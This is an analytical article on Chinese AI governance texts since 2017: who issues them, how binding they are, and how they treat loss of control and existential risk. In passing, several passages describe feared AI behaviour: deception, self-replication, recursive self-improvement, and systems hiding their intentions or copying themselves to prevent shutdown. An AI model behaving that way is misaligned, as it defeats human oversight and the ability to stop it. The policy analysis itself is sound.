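# Chinese government AI governance documents since 2017 and how they treat long-term and existential risk

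## Who issues Chinese AI policy documents and how much each kind binds

Since 2017 the Chinese government and the ruling Communist Party have published national plans, ethics norms, binding rules, technical standards, safety frameworks and diplomatic statements on artificial intelligence (AI). Most deal mainly with economic growth and control over online content. Officials and their advisers now also write about larger dangers, such as AI that people can no longer stop, AI that helps terrorists build a biological weapon, and threats to the survival of humanity.

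These documents differ greatly in how binding they are, so quoting any one of them as "the Chinese position" on AI can mislead. A regulator's rule can keep a chatbot off the market, while a commentary in a Party newspaper doesn't oblige companies to do anything, though officials may read it as a hint of the next rule.

### Party, state and regulators

The Party stands above the state. The National People's Congress' *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), which governs how China makes statutes, puts all legislation under Party leadership. Under general secretary Xi Jinping, the Politburo and the larger Central Committee set policy, and Party commissions apply it in particular fields. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a 2026 briefing, the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission oversees internet regulation, while the Central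 Science and Technology Commission coordinates big state programmes in AI and chips. Party staff also draft laws. NPC Observer's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*, a reference page on that law's history, lists the cyberspace commission's office as one of the law's two principal drafters.

On the state side, the National People's Congress, the legislature, passes the basic laws, and its Standing Committee passes the others. The State Council runs the government. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan 2023), a study for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, compares the State Council to the US Cabinet.

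The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the lead regulator of the internet, data and AI. The Asia Society places it under the cyberspace commission, whereas the China Media Project, a research group, places it directly under the Party's Propaganda Department. They may disagree because the CAC's head, Zhuang Rongwen, also directs the commission's general office and is a deputy head of the Propaganda Department. The CAC, whose main purpose is to control online content, has written China's principal AI rules. According to Sheehan, it drafts a rule with help from experts at other ministries' think tanks, then asks those ministries to co-sign, which wins their support and their help with enforcement.

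Two of those ministries recur in the history of AI policy. The Ministry of Science and Technology handles research policy and has sponsored most of the early work on AI ethics. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology handles industrial policy and supervises the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank and testing body. CAICT publishes research and invites companies to register for its safety assessments, but it does not make rules. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, from the translation newsletter ChinAI, covers the 2026 round of assessments.

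Most AI safety standards come from TC260, the national standards committee on cybersecurity, which works under the CAC's guidance. Companies play a large part in writing them. About forty organisations drafted the main standard for generative AI services, including a research institute of the police ministry and companies that must meet the standard, such as Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek.

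None of these bodies has sole responsibility for extreme AI risk. The Asia Society finds that no Chinese institution both specialises in evaluating the most advanced models and has authority over all the ministries concerned. This is one reason statements about such risk are scattered across so many kinds of document.

### From laws down to newspaper commentary

Laws are the strongest instrument. They bind companies, citizens and government bodies, and only a law may define a crime and its punishment. China has no general AI law. The State Council said in June 2023 that it would start preparing a draft, but the project had stalled by October 2025, according to Caixin Global's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law to Add First Ever AI Clause* (2025). AI legislation is still in the legislature's work plans for 2025 and 2026, but no official draft is public, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory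 Trends in China's AI Governance*, a lawyers' guide.

China's Cybersecurity Law has had one article on AI, Article 20, since January 1, 2026. It directs the state to support AI research and computing infrastructure while strengthening ethics, risk prevention and supervision, but sets no detailed duties for companies. The amendment that added the article also raised the law's maximum fines. According to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026), the maximum rose from 1 million to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) for operators of critical infrastructure, and from 100,000 to 2 million yuan for other network operators. These fines apply to cybersecurity failures with grave results, such as a large data leak, and not to building a model that could escape control.

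The State Council's administrative regulations rank below laws, and departmental rules, usually titled "measures" or "provisions", rank below those regulations. China's best-known AI rules are departmental rules, including those on recommendation algorithms (2021), synthetic media (2022) and generative AI (2023). They bind the companies that offer these services. Exclusion from the market is probably the sanction that matters most to a chatbot developer, because a company must file its model with the CAC before legally launching it. The Asia Society calls this filing system the primary clearance mechanism for generative AI.

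The Legislation Law bars departments from issuing rules that add to anyone's obligations without grounds in a law or in a State Council regulation, decision or order. If a matter falls within the remit of several departments, they must issue the rule jointly or ask the State Council to regulate. The State Council can also annul a departmental rule that it finds inappropriate. The CAC would therefore need grounds in a higher text to create a licensing system for advanced AI. Article 20 may provide those grounds. Legal 500 reads it as a legislative basis for later AI rules, which would make it more important than its soft wording suggests.

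Chinese technical standards are either mandatory or recommended. The National People's Congress' *Standardization Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) bars companies from selling products or providing services that fall short of a mandatory standard. A company that violates this rule faces civil liability, a mark on its credit record and, in serious cases, prosecution. Recommended standards are voluntary, though the state encourages their use.

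Recommended standards can also bind companies in practice. A company that publicly announces that it follows one becomes liable if its products do not comply. A standard can also bind through the filing system. The main standard for generative AI, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), has the code GB/T, which marks a recommended standard, but its drafters wrote it to support filing and testing. A developer who ignores it therefore risks failing the check required to enter the market. Documents that rank below national standards can have the same effect. Ng explained in *AI Policy in China*, a 2024 talk for the Beijing safety organisation Concordia AI, that developers' compulsory self-assessments then largely followed a technical document from TC260. It is less clear how strictly officials apply the details. The 2025 standard's American translators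 doubt that its tougher provisions are enforceable, given how fast Chinese companies are competing to release models.

State Council plans and opinions set goals and assign work to ministries and local governments, whose officials answer to their superiors for the results. The Legislation Law does not list plans or opinions among the instruments it governs, which suggests that a company cannot break the law just by ignoring one. The company can still lose out if officials follow it when they write rules or award funding.

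Ethics norms are weaker still. An expert committee under the Ministry of Science and Technology issued the best-known set in 2021. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, classes it as soft law from a single ministry, which did not necessarily represent the views of the Party leadership. Researchers and companies are supposed to follow such norms, but regulators cannot punish violations on the basis of the norms alone. Nor can they do so on the basis of technical frameworks such as TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, which Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, describe as "not a binding regulatory document".

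Diplomatic texts address other governments. Some treaties create legal duties, but the statements on AI that China has signed or proposed are mostly declarations of principle. Disregarding such a declaration would hurt China's reputation but would not breach a legal duty. The foreign ministry also cannot turn a promise made abroad into a duty at home because, according to the Asia Society, it lacks the rank, budget and technical staff to direct the agencies that manage AI.

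Articles in the Party press have the least legal force. After a major Party meeting in July 2024, an opinion piece in the *People's Daily*, the Central Committee's newspaper, called for research into "frontier safety technology", but it did not require anyone to do that research. The article is useful evidence of how people close to the leadership understood the meeting's decision.

### Political authority is a separate scale

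That ranking is by legal force. A ranking by political authority would put Xi's speeches and the Central Committee's decisions at the top, although neither binds companies directly.

The rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes show how Party policy can become binding regulation. In December 2020, the Central Committee published an outline on law and society. According to Sheehan, it was the first Party policy document to call specifically for measures on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The outline itself imposed no new duties on companies. The CAC then released a draft rule on algorithms in August 2021 and the final version on December 31, and a rule on deepfakes followed in November 2022. These rules required developers to register algorithms, assess their security and label synthetic content.

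Sheehan also found that the CAC had worked to get its favourite issues in front of the Central Committee, so this is not a simple chain of command. Xi, at least up to 2023, seems to have set the general direction of AI policy and left the details to others. His words still rule out options, because no official will make a decision that openly contradicts them.

The Third Plenum of July 2024 shows how a document's political weight can differ from its legal force. Its decision included a call to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence", and Ng counts plenum decisions among the most authoritative signs of what the leadership thinks. A CAC provision on where to put the label on a synthetic video is politically trivial by comparison, but unlike the plenum's call, it is a rule that a company can break.

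### One word for safety and security

The English meaning of the plenum sentence also depends on how the translator renders *anquan* (安全), which covers both "safety" and "security". English-speaking specialists usually use "safety" for preventing accidents and unintended behaviour, and "security" for stopping attackers, spies and saboteurs.

In a 2018 speech, Xi said China must ensure that AI is *anquan*, reliable and controllable, and officials have repeated the sentence ever since. *Anquan* can mean "safe" or "secure". Xi seems to want engineers to build systems that do not harm people by accident if it means "safe", and a technology that foreign powers cannot cut off or subvert if it means "secure". Sheehan judges from the context that Xi meant national security and sovereign control, not the technical safety of the systems.

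Translators disagree about whether to use "security" or "safety". The 2025 generative AI standard has "security" in its own English title, but translators at Georgetown University chose "safety", reasoning that the text mainly concerns accidents and unforeseen problems. DigiChina's *Key Chinese Think Tank's "AI Security White Paper" (Excerpts)* (2019) uses "security" in a passage that refers to Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics and Stephen Hawking, where many English readers would expect "safety".

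Even a good translation of "AI safety" can mislead, so the surrounding text is usually a better guide to its meaning. The China Media Project points out that the 2025 standard covers 31 risks, and that violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity, head the list. A Chinese company that promises "AI safety" may have these in mind. In the plenum decision, however, the call for AI oversight appears among passages on disaster relief, food and drug safety and biosecurity, while online content is covered in another section. Sheehan argues that *anquan* ("safety") in the call for AI oversight refers to large-scale threats to the public.

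### Terms for extreme risk

An existential risk is a risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large-scale harm, such as mass casualties, that need not end humanity. An engineered epidemic that kills ten million people would be catastrophic but not existential.

Chinese authors do not always distinguish existential from catastrophic risk. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote in 2025 that TC260 had brought AI's "existential risks" into policy, citing as examples the use of AI to develop weapons of mass destruction and AI that evolves uncontrollable behaviour. Either could be existential in an extreme case, but the use of AI to make weapons is more often a catastrophic risk. It therefore helps to check which event a Chinese commentator means by "existential".

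Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and frontier risks are the dangers that come with their new abilities. TC260's February 2024 technical document used "long-term risks" for much the same dangers, including deception, self-replication and help with biological or chemical weapons.

Loss of control (*shikong*, 失控) occurs when an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily correct or stop it. It can range from one runaway program to the permanent defeat of humanity, and only the most extreme cases are existential. The phrase also has a political undertone in China. Sheehan and Singer note that an AI beyond human control would also be beyond the Party's control, which gives the leadership its own reason to worry.

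### Four questions for any text

Four questions make it possible to compare a law with a speech or a technical annex.

1. Which danger is at issue? "AI *anquan*" can refer to leaked data, forbidden speech, a biological weapon or a system that nobody can switch off.

2. Is there an account of how the danger would arise? The ethics norms of 2021 include a call to keep AI under human control, without a story of how people might lose it. In a research paper of the same year, the computer scientist Wen Gao, who has lectured the Politburo on AI, did supply one with several co-authors: an AI improves itself again and again until it far surpasses human intelligence, and the outcome is catastrophic unless people have prepared countermeasures.

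3. Who must obey? The answer may be every developer, only those that offer a service to the public, only government departments, or no one.

4. What exactly must they do? If the duty is to keep AI "controllable", developers can decide for themselves what that means. Under the 2025 standard, at least 90 percent of a model's sampled outputs must be free of the listed risks, and an inspector can count.

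## The 2017 national AI plan and what it said about risk, 2017–2018

In July 2017 the State Council published the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, its strategy for making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. It was the first text in which the Chinese government outlined safety measures for AI, according to Jeffrey Ding's *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018), a study for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. Those measures mostly concern jobs, privacy, liability and state secrets. The plan's only possible reference to AI escaping human control is the phrase "robot alienation", whose meaning even careful readers could only guess.

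### How the plan came about

In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of the board game Go. Ding reports that two professors who advised on the plan called the match a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that alarmed the United States in 1957.

Ding warns against treating the plan as the start of Chinese AI policy, though. In May 2016, four agencies issued the *"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan* (translated by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre) for the AI industry. It promoted smart homes, self-driving cars, wearables and robots. In February 2017, the state added "Artificial Intelligence 2.0", a proposal from the Chinese Academy of Engineering, to its list of heavily funded science megaprojects.

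The Ministry of Science and Technology seems to have driven the 2017 plan. In *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, Creemers, Triolo and colleagues (2017) describe the ministry as waning and point out that the plan connects AI with almost every other major science programme. That may help explain why so much of the plan reads like a research budget.

According to Triolo and Goodrich's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018), the same ministry led the office that carried out the plan, together with 15 other agencies. The ministry also announced a 27-person advisory committee, whose specialities ranged from machine vision to farming and immunology. One member worked on cybersecurity, but AI safety and ethics were not among the listed specialities. Triolo and Goodrich expected the CAC, which later wrote the binding AI rules, to have less influence over the industry than the big economic and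 science ministries.

### Structure and targets

The plan has six parts. The first two describe the strategic situation and set out principles and targets. The third and longest sets out tasks in research, the "smart economy", the "intelligent society", military-civilian integration, infrastructure and megaprojects. Shorter parts cover funding, "guarantee measures" and organisation. The guarantee measures include law, ethics and safety, alongside tax breaks, patents, retraining and AI lessons in schools. The State Council thus presented law, ethics and safety as support for growth. The heading of the passage on law refers to "laws, regulations, and ethical norms that promote the development of AI" in the *Full Translation* (2017) by DigiChina, a translation project then based at the think tank New America.

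The plan sets targets for three dates:

| Year | Standing of Chinese AI | Core AI industry | Related industries | Law, ethics and safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan | First ethical norms, policies and regulations, in some areas |
| 2025 | World-leading in some technologies and applications | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan | First system of laws, norms and policies; capabilities for "AI security assessment and control" |
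| 2030 | World's primary AI innovation centre | Over 1 trillion yuan (about $151 billion at the time) | Over 10 trillion yuan | More comprehensive laws, norms and policies |

The 2020 target for the core industry implied tenfold growth in three years, by Ding's estimate. The plan has no comparable measure for its safety targets. It sets a 2025 goal of being able to assess and control AI *anquan* but doesn't define "control". The word probably means keeping ordinary risks down, since nothing in the surrounding text concerns a machine that disobeys. In June 2019, before the first deadline, a committee set up by the implementation office issued the promised ethics text, the *Governance Principles for a New Generation of AI* (新一代人工智能治理原则).

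Three passages in the plan deal directly with the dangers of AI: an early paragraph on uncertainty, the guarantee measure on law and ethics, and the one on safety supervision. Together they make up about 5% of the English text. The share is still below 10% if the paragraphs on technical standards and retraining workers are included.

The plan also treats AI as a tool for keeping order, so counting the word *anquan* would give a different impression. Its section on using AI for public safety covers video analysis, biometric identification, counter-terrorism, food inspection and earthquake warnings. In the opening part, the State Council expects AI to play an "irreplaceable role" in maintaining social stability.

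### What the risk passages contain

The paragraph on uncertainty describes AI as a disruptive technology that may change the structure of employment, unsettle the law, violate privacy and challenge international norms. It predicts far-reaching effects on government, economic security, social stability and global governance. The State Council plans to keep "vigorously developing" AI while taking early precautions so that its development stays "safe, reliable, and controllable". The paragraph does not suggest that some systems might be too dangerous to build.

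The passage on law and ethics is more practical. It calls for research on civil and criminal responsibility when AI causes harm, and for a system to trace harm to whoever is responsible. It gives priority to safety rules for self-driving cars and service robots because they are closest to wide use. The State Council also wants a code of conduct for people who design AI products, assessments of AI's potential hazards and benefits, and solutions for emergencies in "complex AI scenarios", though it doesn't describe any such emergency.

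The same passage commits China to studying shared international problems "such as robot alienation and safety supervision". This is the only phrase in the plan that might refer to AI turning against human purposes. Users of LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI safety, commented on its meaning under fortyeridania's post *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (2017), which linked to the analysis of the same title by Creemers and colleagues. Wei Dai, a computer scientist, explained that the Chinese term, *yihua* (异化), combines characters for "different" and "transform" and usually refers to Marx's theory of alienation. Wei Dai found few uses of it with "robot" outside the plan, and guessed that the drafters meant robots developing alien values. David Krueger passed on a friend's suggestion that it meant the alienation of people who lose their jobs to robots.

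Wei Dai's guess seems somewhat more likely, because the phrase appears next to safety supervision and the plan covers job losses elsewhere, under retraining. But the plan doesn't explain the phrase or attach a task to it, and Creemers cautions that the drafters included several phrases only "to soothe ruffled feathers" in the bureaucracy. The phrase may be there because one adviser cared about robots' values, which would make it weak evidence that the State Council feared losing control of AI in 2017.

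The plan does not discuss a "singularity", a hypothetical point at which machine intelligence outruns human understanding or control. It mentions machines that surpass people only as a research goal. A passage on combining human and machine intelligence directs scientists to seek systems whose learning and reflection "approach or exceed human intelligence levels". The plan also lists "superhuman sensing" among its aims, and it gives no warning about either goal.

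### Two translations of the passage on supervision

The plan's passage on supervision is the most relevant to AI safety policy because it covers monitoring, testing and certification. Wei Dai retranslated the passage in August 2017 because the published translation rendered *anquan* as "security" regardless of context.

In DigiChina's translation, the government is to establish an "AI security supervision and evaluation system", with early warnings from "AI security monitoring" and a programme of "AI security certification". Wei Dai used "safety" instead of "security" in all three places. "Safety" also covers accidents, such as a car steering wrongly on a bend or a medical system giving a wrong diagnosis. Wei Dai kept "national security" and "cybersecurity" where the Chinese was specific, and used "safety and security" for the general protection system.

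The new translation also clarifies how supervision is supposed to work. The published version has a confusingly worded clause about "design accountability" and "application of the supervision of a two-tiered regulatory structure". Wei Dai makes the two tiers clear: designers are responsible for their designs, and regulators monitor how people use the products. Oversight would then run from the algorithm through product development to deployment, which could matter for advanced AI because some dangers arise before a product reaches the public.

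A smaller difference concerns testing. DigiChina's translation lists complexity, uncertainty and interpretability (how far people can understand why a system does what it does) as subjects for evaluation, and puts testing methods in a separate sentence. Wei Dai's version refers to tests and benchmarks for those properties, so it reads more like a technical safety programme.

"Safety" is probably the better word for the sentences on testing and certification, while "security" suits the opening, which deals with national security and state secrets. The passage is not about extreme risk in either translation. In both, the government concentrates on employment in the short term and on social ethics in the long term, and "long-term" does not refer to the survival of humanity.

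### The four questions applied to the plan

The plan describes mainly social and political dangers: unemployment, invasions of privacy, leaks of secrets, misuse of data, and disorder. Even if "robot alienation" refers to machines with alien values, the plan does not say how bad the result might be. No passage describes mass casualties or human extinction.

The plan also says little about how AI would cause harm. The cause of unemployment is clear, because AI is to take over repetitive work. But the plan does not explain how an AI system might become uncontrollable, saying only that AI is complex and uncertain and that its development should remain controllable.

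In the opening notice of *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), the State Council asks provincial governments, ministries and institutions directly under central control to implement the plan carefully. The notice is not addressed to companies. The plan provides for annual and mid-term assessments of progress, which gave officials a reason to act on it.

The plan is vague about what officials must do about safety. It tells them to "strengthen" research, "establish" systems and "promote" industry self-discipline. It also calls for tougher penalties for abusing data, violating privacy and acting unethically, but regulators would have needed other rules to impose them. The plan includes no test that a dangerous model must pass, no capability level at which work must stop, and no duty to report a system that behaves unexpectedly.

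### The industry ministry's action plan and the standards white paper

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology turned part of the plan into a three-year action plan in December 2017. DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) of it lists exact product targets for 2020. Medical imaging systems should detect more than 95 percent of common diseases in several organs, with under 1 percent false negatives. Face recognition in complex, moving scenes should be correct over 90 percent of the time, and speech recognition should average 96 percent accuracy.

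The safety targets are much looser. The ministry wanted third-party testing of the reliability and safety of important products, and better ways to find software flaws, detect attacks and respond to them. By 2020 it wanted a "framework" for preventing and controlling AI security problems, and an initial platform for sharing information on threats. These measures mostly concern cybersecurity for smart cars and smart homes. The ministry set no target for ethics and included no work on AI acting against its operators' wishes.

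A white paper on AI standards went further. The China Electronics Standardization Institute, a think tank under the industry ministry, published it on January 24, 2018, according to CSET's *Artificial Intelligence Standardization White Paper*. Synced's *China Aims to Get the Jump on AI Standardization* (2018) reported that it ran to 98 pages and that some 30 institutes, universities and companies contributed. They included Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and the Chinese arms of IBM and Intel.

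Its section on safety, in DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) of excerpts, gives some of the reasoning that the State Council's plan lacks. According to the section, a running AI system can make decisions without further instructions from a controller. Those decisions "may have unforeseen consequences for humanity", and the system's developers may be unable to predict the risks. The section contrasts AI with nuclear technology, which needs costly infrastructure. Anyone with the right skills can make AI products, and the public cannot track how the programs run or easily control how they spread.

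The contributors inferred that designers must give AI goals consistent with the interests and morals of most people, so that it makes relatively safe decisions even in unfamiliar surroundings. This is close to what researchers call the alignment problem, which is how to make AI pursue what people actually want. But the section doesn't describe any scenario in which an AI resists correction or improves itself beyond human control. It soon moves on to more detailed advice about liability, biased university admissions and personal data.

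The white paper was not binding, but it could influence later standards, which mattered a good deal to the government. DigiChina's *Chinese Interests Take a Big Seat at the AI Governance Table* (2018) counts 24 uses of the Chinese word for "standards" in the 2017 plan, compared with 26 of "policy". In April 2018, Beijing hosted a meeting of a new international committee on AI standards. Chinese officials saw work on standards as a way to lead on AI ethics and safety and to help Chinese companies sell their products.

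### What outside readers concluded

Foreign analysts focused mostly on the ambition for 2030 and disagreed about how seriously to take it. Creemers compared the plan to a Santa's list, with many wishes and little on how to fulfil them except by spending money. He still thought dismissing it would be a mistake, because officials had used political capital to draft it. In the same collection, Triolo and Webster called the plan's recognition that AI needs rules and ethical principles "uncommonly foresighted". That praise was fair in 2017 if taken as praise for planning to make rules.

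Ding examined extreme risk most closely. He noted that the government had given no specifics beyond its dated targets for laws, norms and assessment. Chinese institutions also took little part in Western work on AI safety. Andrew Ng, then at Baidu, was the only one of more than 150 people at the 2017 Asilomar conference on beneficial AI, in California, who worked for a Chinese institution. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, funded 37 researchers through a safety grant programme, none of whom did the funded research at a Chinese institution.

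Absence from Western meetings is weak evidence of indifference, however, and one of the myths Ding wanted to correct was that there was "little to no discussion" of AI safety in China. In November 2017 researchers from Tencent and CAICT published a book that discussed in detail the Asilomar AI Principles, a set of 23 guidelines for AI research. The book called for "strong regulations" and "controlling spells" for AI. At its launch, the dean of Tsinghua University's law school argued for embracing AI without excessive worry, while another legal scholar wanted to confront the problems early. In 2018 Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wrote a long essay on the risks of superintelligence that went well beyond the official texts. Ding translated it in *ChinAI Newsletter #14*.

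### October 2018: the legislature and the Politburo

Chinese leaders also heard about such fears, at least as something to rebut. On October 26, 2018, the computer scientist Tan Tieniu lectured the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress on AI (the date is from *China-Internal*, a bulletin of the Indian think tank CCAS). The text of the lecture is in *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy* (2018). Tan described an "angel camp" and a "devil camp" that believes AI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons. He called the idea that robots will rule the world within 30 years and enslave humanity a misconception that could harm AI's development. He said general AI, which could handle many kinds of tasks as people do, was still at its starting stage.

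Tan did cite a report by Oxford, Cambridge, OpenAI and others on malicious uses of AI, and he told the legislators that China's lawmaking and risk management lagged behind its AI industry. He listed "loss of control over security" first among possible social problems but did not explain it. His examples concerned legal status, privacy, bias and traffic rules. He also mentioned an Oxford report, which must be Ding's, that put China's AI capabilities at about half of America's.

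Five days later the Politburo held its own study session. Gao Wen, who later co-authored a paper on the catastrophic potential of self-improving AI, gave the lecture. The official report gives no details of what he told the leaders but covers Xi Jinping's speech at length. In DigiChina's *Translation* (2018), nearly all of the speech is about research, industry, public services and China's place in the technological competition. Near the end, Xi called for analysing and preventing AI's potential risks, protecting the people's interests and national security, and ensuring that AI is "secure, reliable, and controllable". He then asked for research on legal and ethical issues, and for laws to keep AI's development healthy.

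The State Council's plan had already used Xi's three adjectives, though DigiChina's translators rendered one of them as "safe" in the plan and "secure" in the speech. Xi gave the formula the Party leader's authority but did not describe what AI might do if people failed to control it. He also wanted core AI technologies "firmly grasped in our own hands", which supports Sheehan's reading of *anquan* in this speech. The Hong Kong newspaper SCMP, in *Develop and control*, likewise treated the session as a sign of China's ambition for technological dominance. The Politburo holds a study session roughly every six weeks, but did not devote another to AI until April 2025, according to CSET (2025).

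## Ethics principles, norms and review rules, 2019–2023

From 2019 on, Chinese scientists, ministries and the Party leadership wrote the ethics texts that the 2017 plan had promised. The most explicit text on superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks) came from a Beijing research institute and is not binding. The state's texts are vaguer about advanced AI, but they led to an ethics review that developers must pass before starting certain projects. AI has had its own version of that review since 2026.

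| Date | Text | Who issued it | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | Beijing AI Principles | A state-backed institute, with universities and companies | None; not a government document |
| June 2019 | Governance Principles | Expert committee under the science ministry | Advisory |
| January 2021 | Guide to AI ethical risks | TC260 | Voluntary |
| September 2021 | Ethical Norms | The same expert committee | Soft law |
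| December 2021 and November 2022 | Position papers on military AI and AI ethics | China's diplomats at the United Nations | Declarations to other governments |
| March 2022 | Opinions on science and technology ethics | General offices of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council | Instructions to officials and research organisations |
| Autumn 2023 | Ethics review measures (trial) | Science ministry and nine other departments | Binding on research organisations, including companies |
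| March 2026 | AI ethics review measures (trial) | Industry ministry and nine other departments | Binding on organisations that develop AI |

### Two sets of principles in 2019

On May 25, 2019, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence released the Beijing AI Principles. A report by the state news agency Xinhua, *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019), lists the co-signatories, none of them a ministry: Peking University, Tsinghua University, two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and an industry league with members such as Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent.

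Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, led the drafting of the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*. The 15 principles cover research, use and governance. In the English text from the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, the last principle, "Long-term Planning", calls for "continuous research on the potential risks" of augmented intelligence, artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that can handle most kinds of tasks as well as people can) and superintelligence. It also calls for "strategic designs" to keep future AI good for society and the natural world.

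Research alone would satisfy that clause. The Beijing AI Principles set no level of capability at which developers should stop, and they don't describe what a superintelligent system might do. But they do name superintelligence as a source of risk, which was a step beyond the 2017 plan, where machines that exceed human intelligence appear only as a research goal. Another principle calls for cooperation to avoid a "malicious AI race". It was unusual for Chinese institutions to sign this two years after the State Council had set a date for leading the world in AI. *Beijing AI Principles a step in the right direction* (2019), a commentary on the news site TechNode, rated the principles above the "bland" ones the OECD had just adopted, but found that they lacked concrete steps for implementation.

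The government's version, the Governance Principles, followed on June 17. It came from an expert committee on AI governance that the science ministry had set up that March under Xue Lan of Tsinghua University. The committee's seven members included Zeng and people from the retailer JD.com and the face recognition firm Megvii. The document has eight headings, and the passage on advanced AI comes at the end of the last one, "Agile governance". In DigiChina's translation, it reads, "Continue to research and anticipate potential future risks from increasingly advanced AI". It then calls for ensuring that AI always moves in a direction "beneficial to society".

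The two clauses are so alike that Zeng may well have brought the idea to the committee. But the committee's text does not use the words "AGI" or "superintelligence", and "increasingly advanced AI" could include modest improvements to existing systems such as face recognition. The committee had reasons to be cautious, since it was writing for a ministry whose main job was to promote research, and eight months earlier Tan Tieniu had told the legislature's leaders that fear of robot rule was a misconception that could harm the field.

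At least one member of the state's ethics committee held much stronger views on AI risk than anything in the committee's vaguely worded principles. In a later briefing to the UN Security Council, Zeng spoke of "the risk of AI replacing and causing the extinction of humankind". *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (MIRI, 2026) quotes the briefing and also counts Xue among the Chinese scientists who have expressed concern about the deadly potential of superhuman AI. MIRI, an American non-profit that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, has an interest in finding such allies, but Zeng's statement needs little interpretation.

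### Loss of control and the right to switch off, 2021

In January 2021 TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, issued a short guide to preventing ethical risks from AI. The guide was for people who research, design, make, deploy or use AI, according to SESEC (2021), a European project that follows Chinese standards. Four of the guide's five risks are social or legal: harm to social values, infringement of individual rights, unfairness, and blurred responsibility. The other is loss of control (*shikong*), which means that an AI's behaviour and effects go beyond what its developers, makers and deployers planned, understand and can control.

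That definition is broad enough to cover both an AI agent that evades its operators and a recommendation algorithm that makes teenagers miserable in ways nobody at the company foresaw. The guide is therefore an early official use of the term, but weak evidence that TC260 was thinking about human survival. The category was still in use in April 2025, when the China Center for Information Industry Development, a think tank under the industry ministry, sorted AI's ethical risks under the same five headings in *Research on AI Ethics Risks and Governance*.

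The guide's practical advice was voluntary and more specific than the 2019 principles. Freshfields' *China “standardises” AI ethics*, a law firm's commentary, highlights recommendations for failsafe mechanisms that allow manual intervention, reviews after incidents, and records of how developers chose their data and algorithms. Under the guide, AI should not be the sole basis for decisions in public services, finance, health, welfare or education.

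In September 2021, the science ministry's expert committee published the Ethical Norms for New Generation AI, which cover managing, developing, supplying and using AI. Asia Growth Partners' *Ethical Norms for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence*, a consultancy's overview, lists six basic principles, including "ensuring controllability and trustworthiness". Under that principle, people have the right to refuse an AI service, and to leave an interaction with AI or halt an AI system at any time, and AI must always remain under human control.

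The right to halt an AI system comes closer than anything else in these norms to addressing the central worry about advanced AI, which is that people could lose control of it. The right helps only if people can still shut the system down, and researchers who worry about this fear systems that would hide their intentions, copy themselves elsewhere or otherwise prevent a shutdown. The committee gave no guidance on how to keep shutdown possible as systems become more capable.

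In December 2021, China submitted a position paper on military AI to a United Nations conference on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which governments discuss autonomous weapons. China urged governments to keep weapon systems under human control and to make sure that people can halt them at any time. It also urged countries not to use AI to pursue absolute military advantage, a message presumably meant for the United States.

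The position paper of November 2022 covered AI ethics more generally. China wanted governments to make developers restrain themselves, avoid immature technologies that might have serious consequences, and keep AI under human control. Neither paper covered superintelligence. The 2021 paper is relevant to catastrophic risk because a weapon that acts against orders could start or widen a war, but its proposals concern the conduct of armed forces, not the development of ever more capable AI. Both papers also left each government to decide what human control requires.

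### The Party takes up research ethics, 2022

Science and technology ethics gained political priority in March 2022, when the general offices of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council jointly issued opinions on the subject. The science ministry had published a draft the previous July under the title "Guiding Opinions". CSET's translation, *Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* (2025), describes the change to "Opinions" as a downgrade in authority. However, the bodies that issued the final version outrank any ministry, which probably matters more than the change in title.

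The opinions cover all of science. They mention AI in three places, each time after life science and medicine, and never refer specifically to advanced AI. The most relevant clause is the principle of controlling risk, which requires researchers to "objectively assess and prudently deal with uncertainties and technology application risks". They must also avoid the misuse of their results and any danger to "societal security, public security, biological security, or ecological security". A model that helped someone engineer a virus would clearly breach that principle, as would a laboratory leak unrelated to AI.

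The opinions describe extreme AI risk less well than the 2019 texts, but they add requirements and penalties that the earlier texts lack. They require organisations to carry out ethics reviews, and they instruct a national ethics commission to draw up a list of high-risk activities that researchers must register. Penalties for violations include stopping the research, recovering the funding, withdrawing honours and professional certificates, and barring offenders from government-funded work. Party members also face Party discipline.

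The Party and the State Council also wanted officials to study legislation on ethics in life science, medicine and AI between 2021 and 2025, and to turn important norms into laws and regulations "in a timely fashion". Zeng (2022) welcomed the opinions in *Deep Coordination among Development, Ethics, and Governance of Science and Technology* and called their implementation crucial to the kind of science China would have.

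### How an ethics review works

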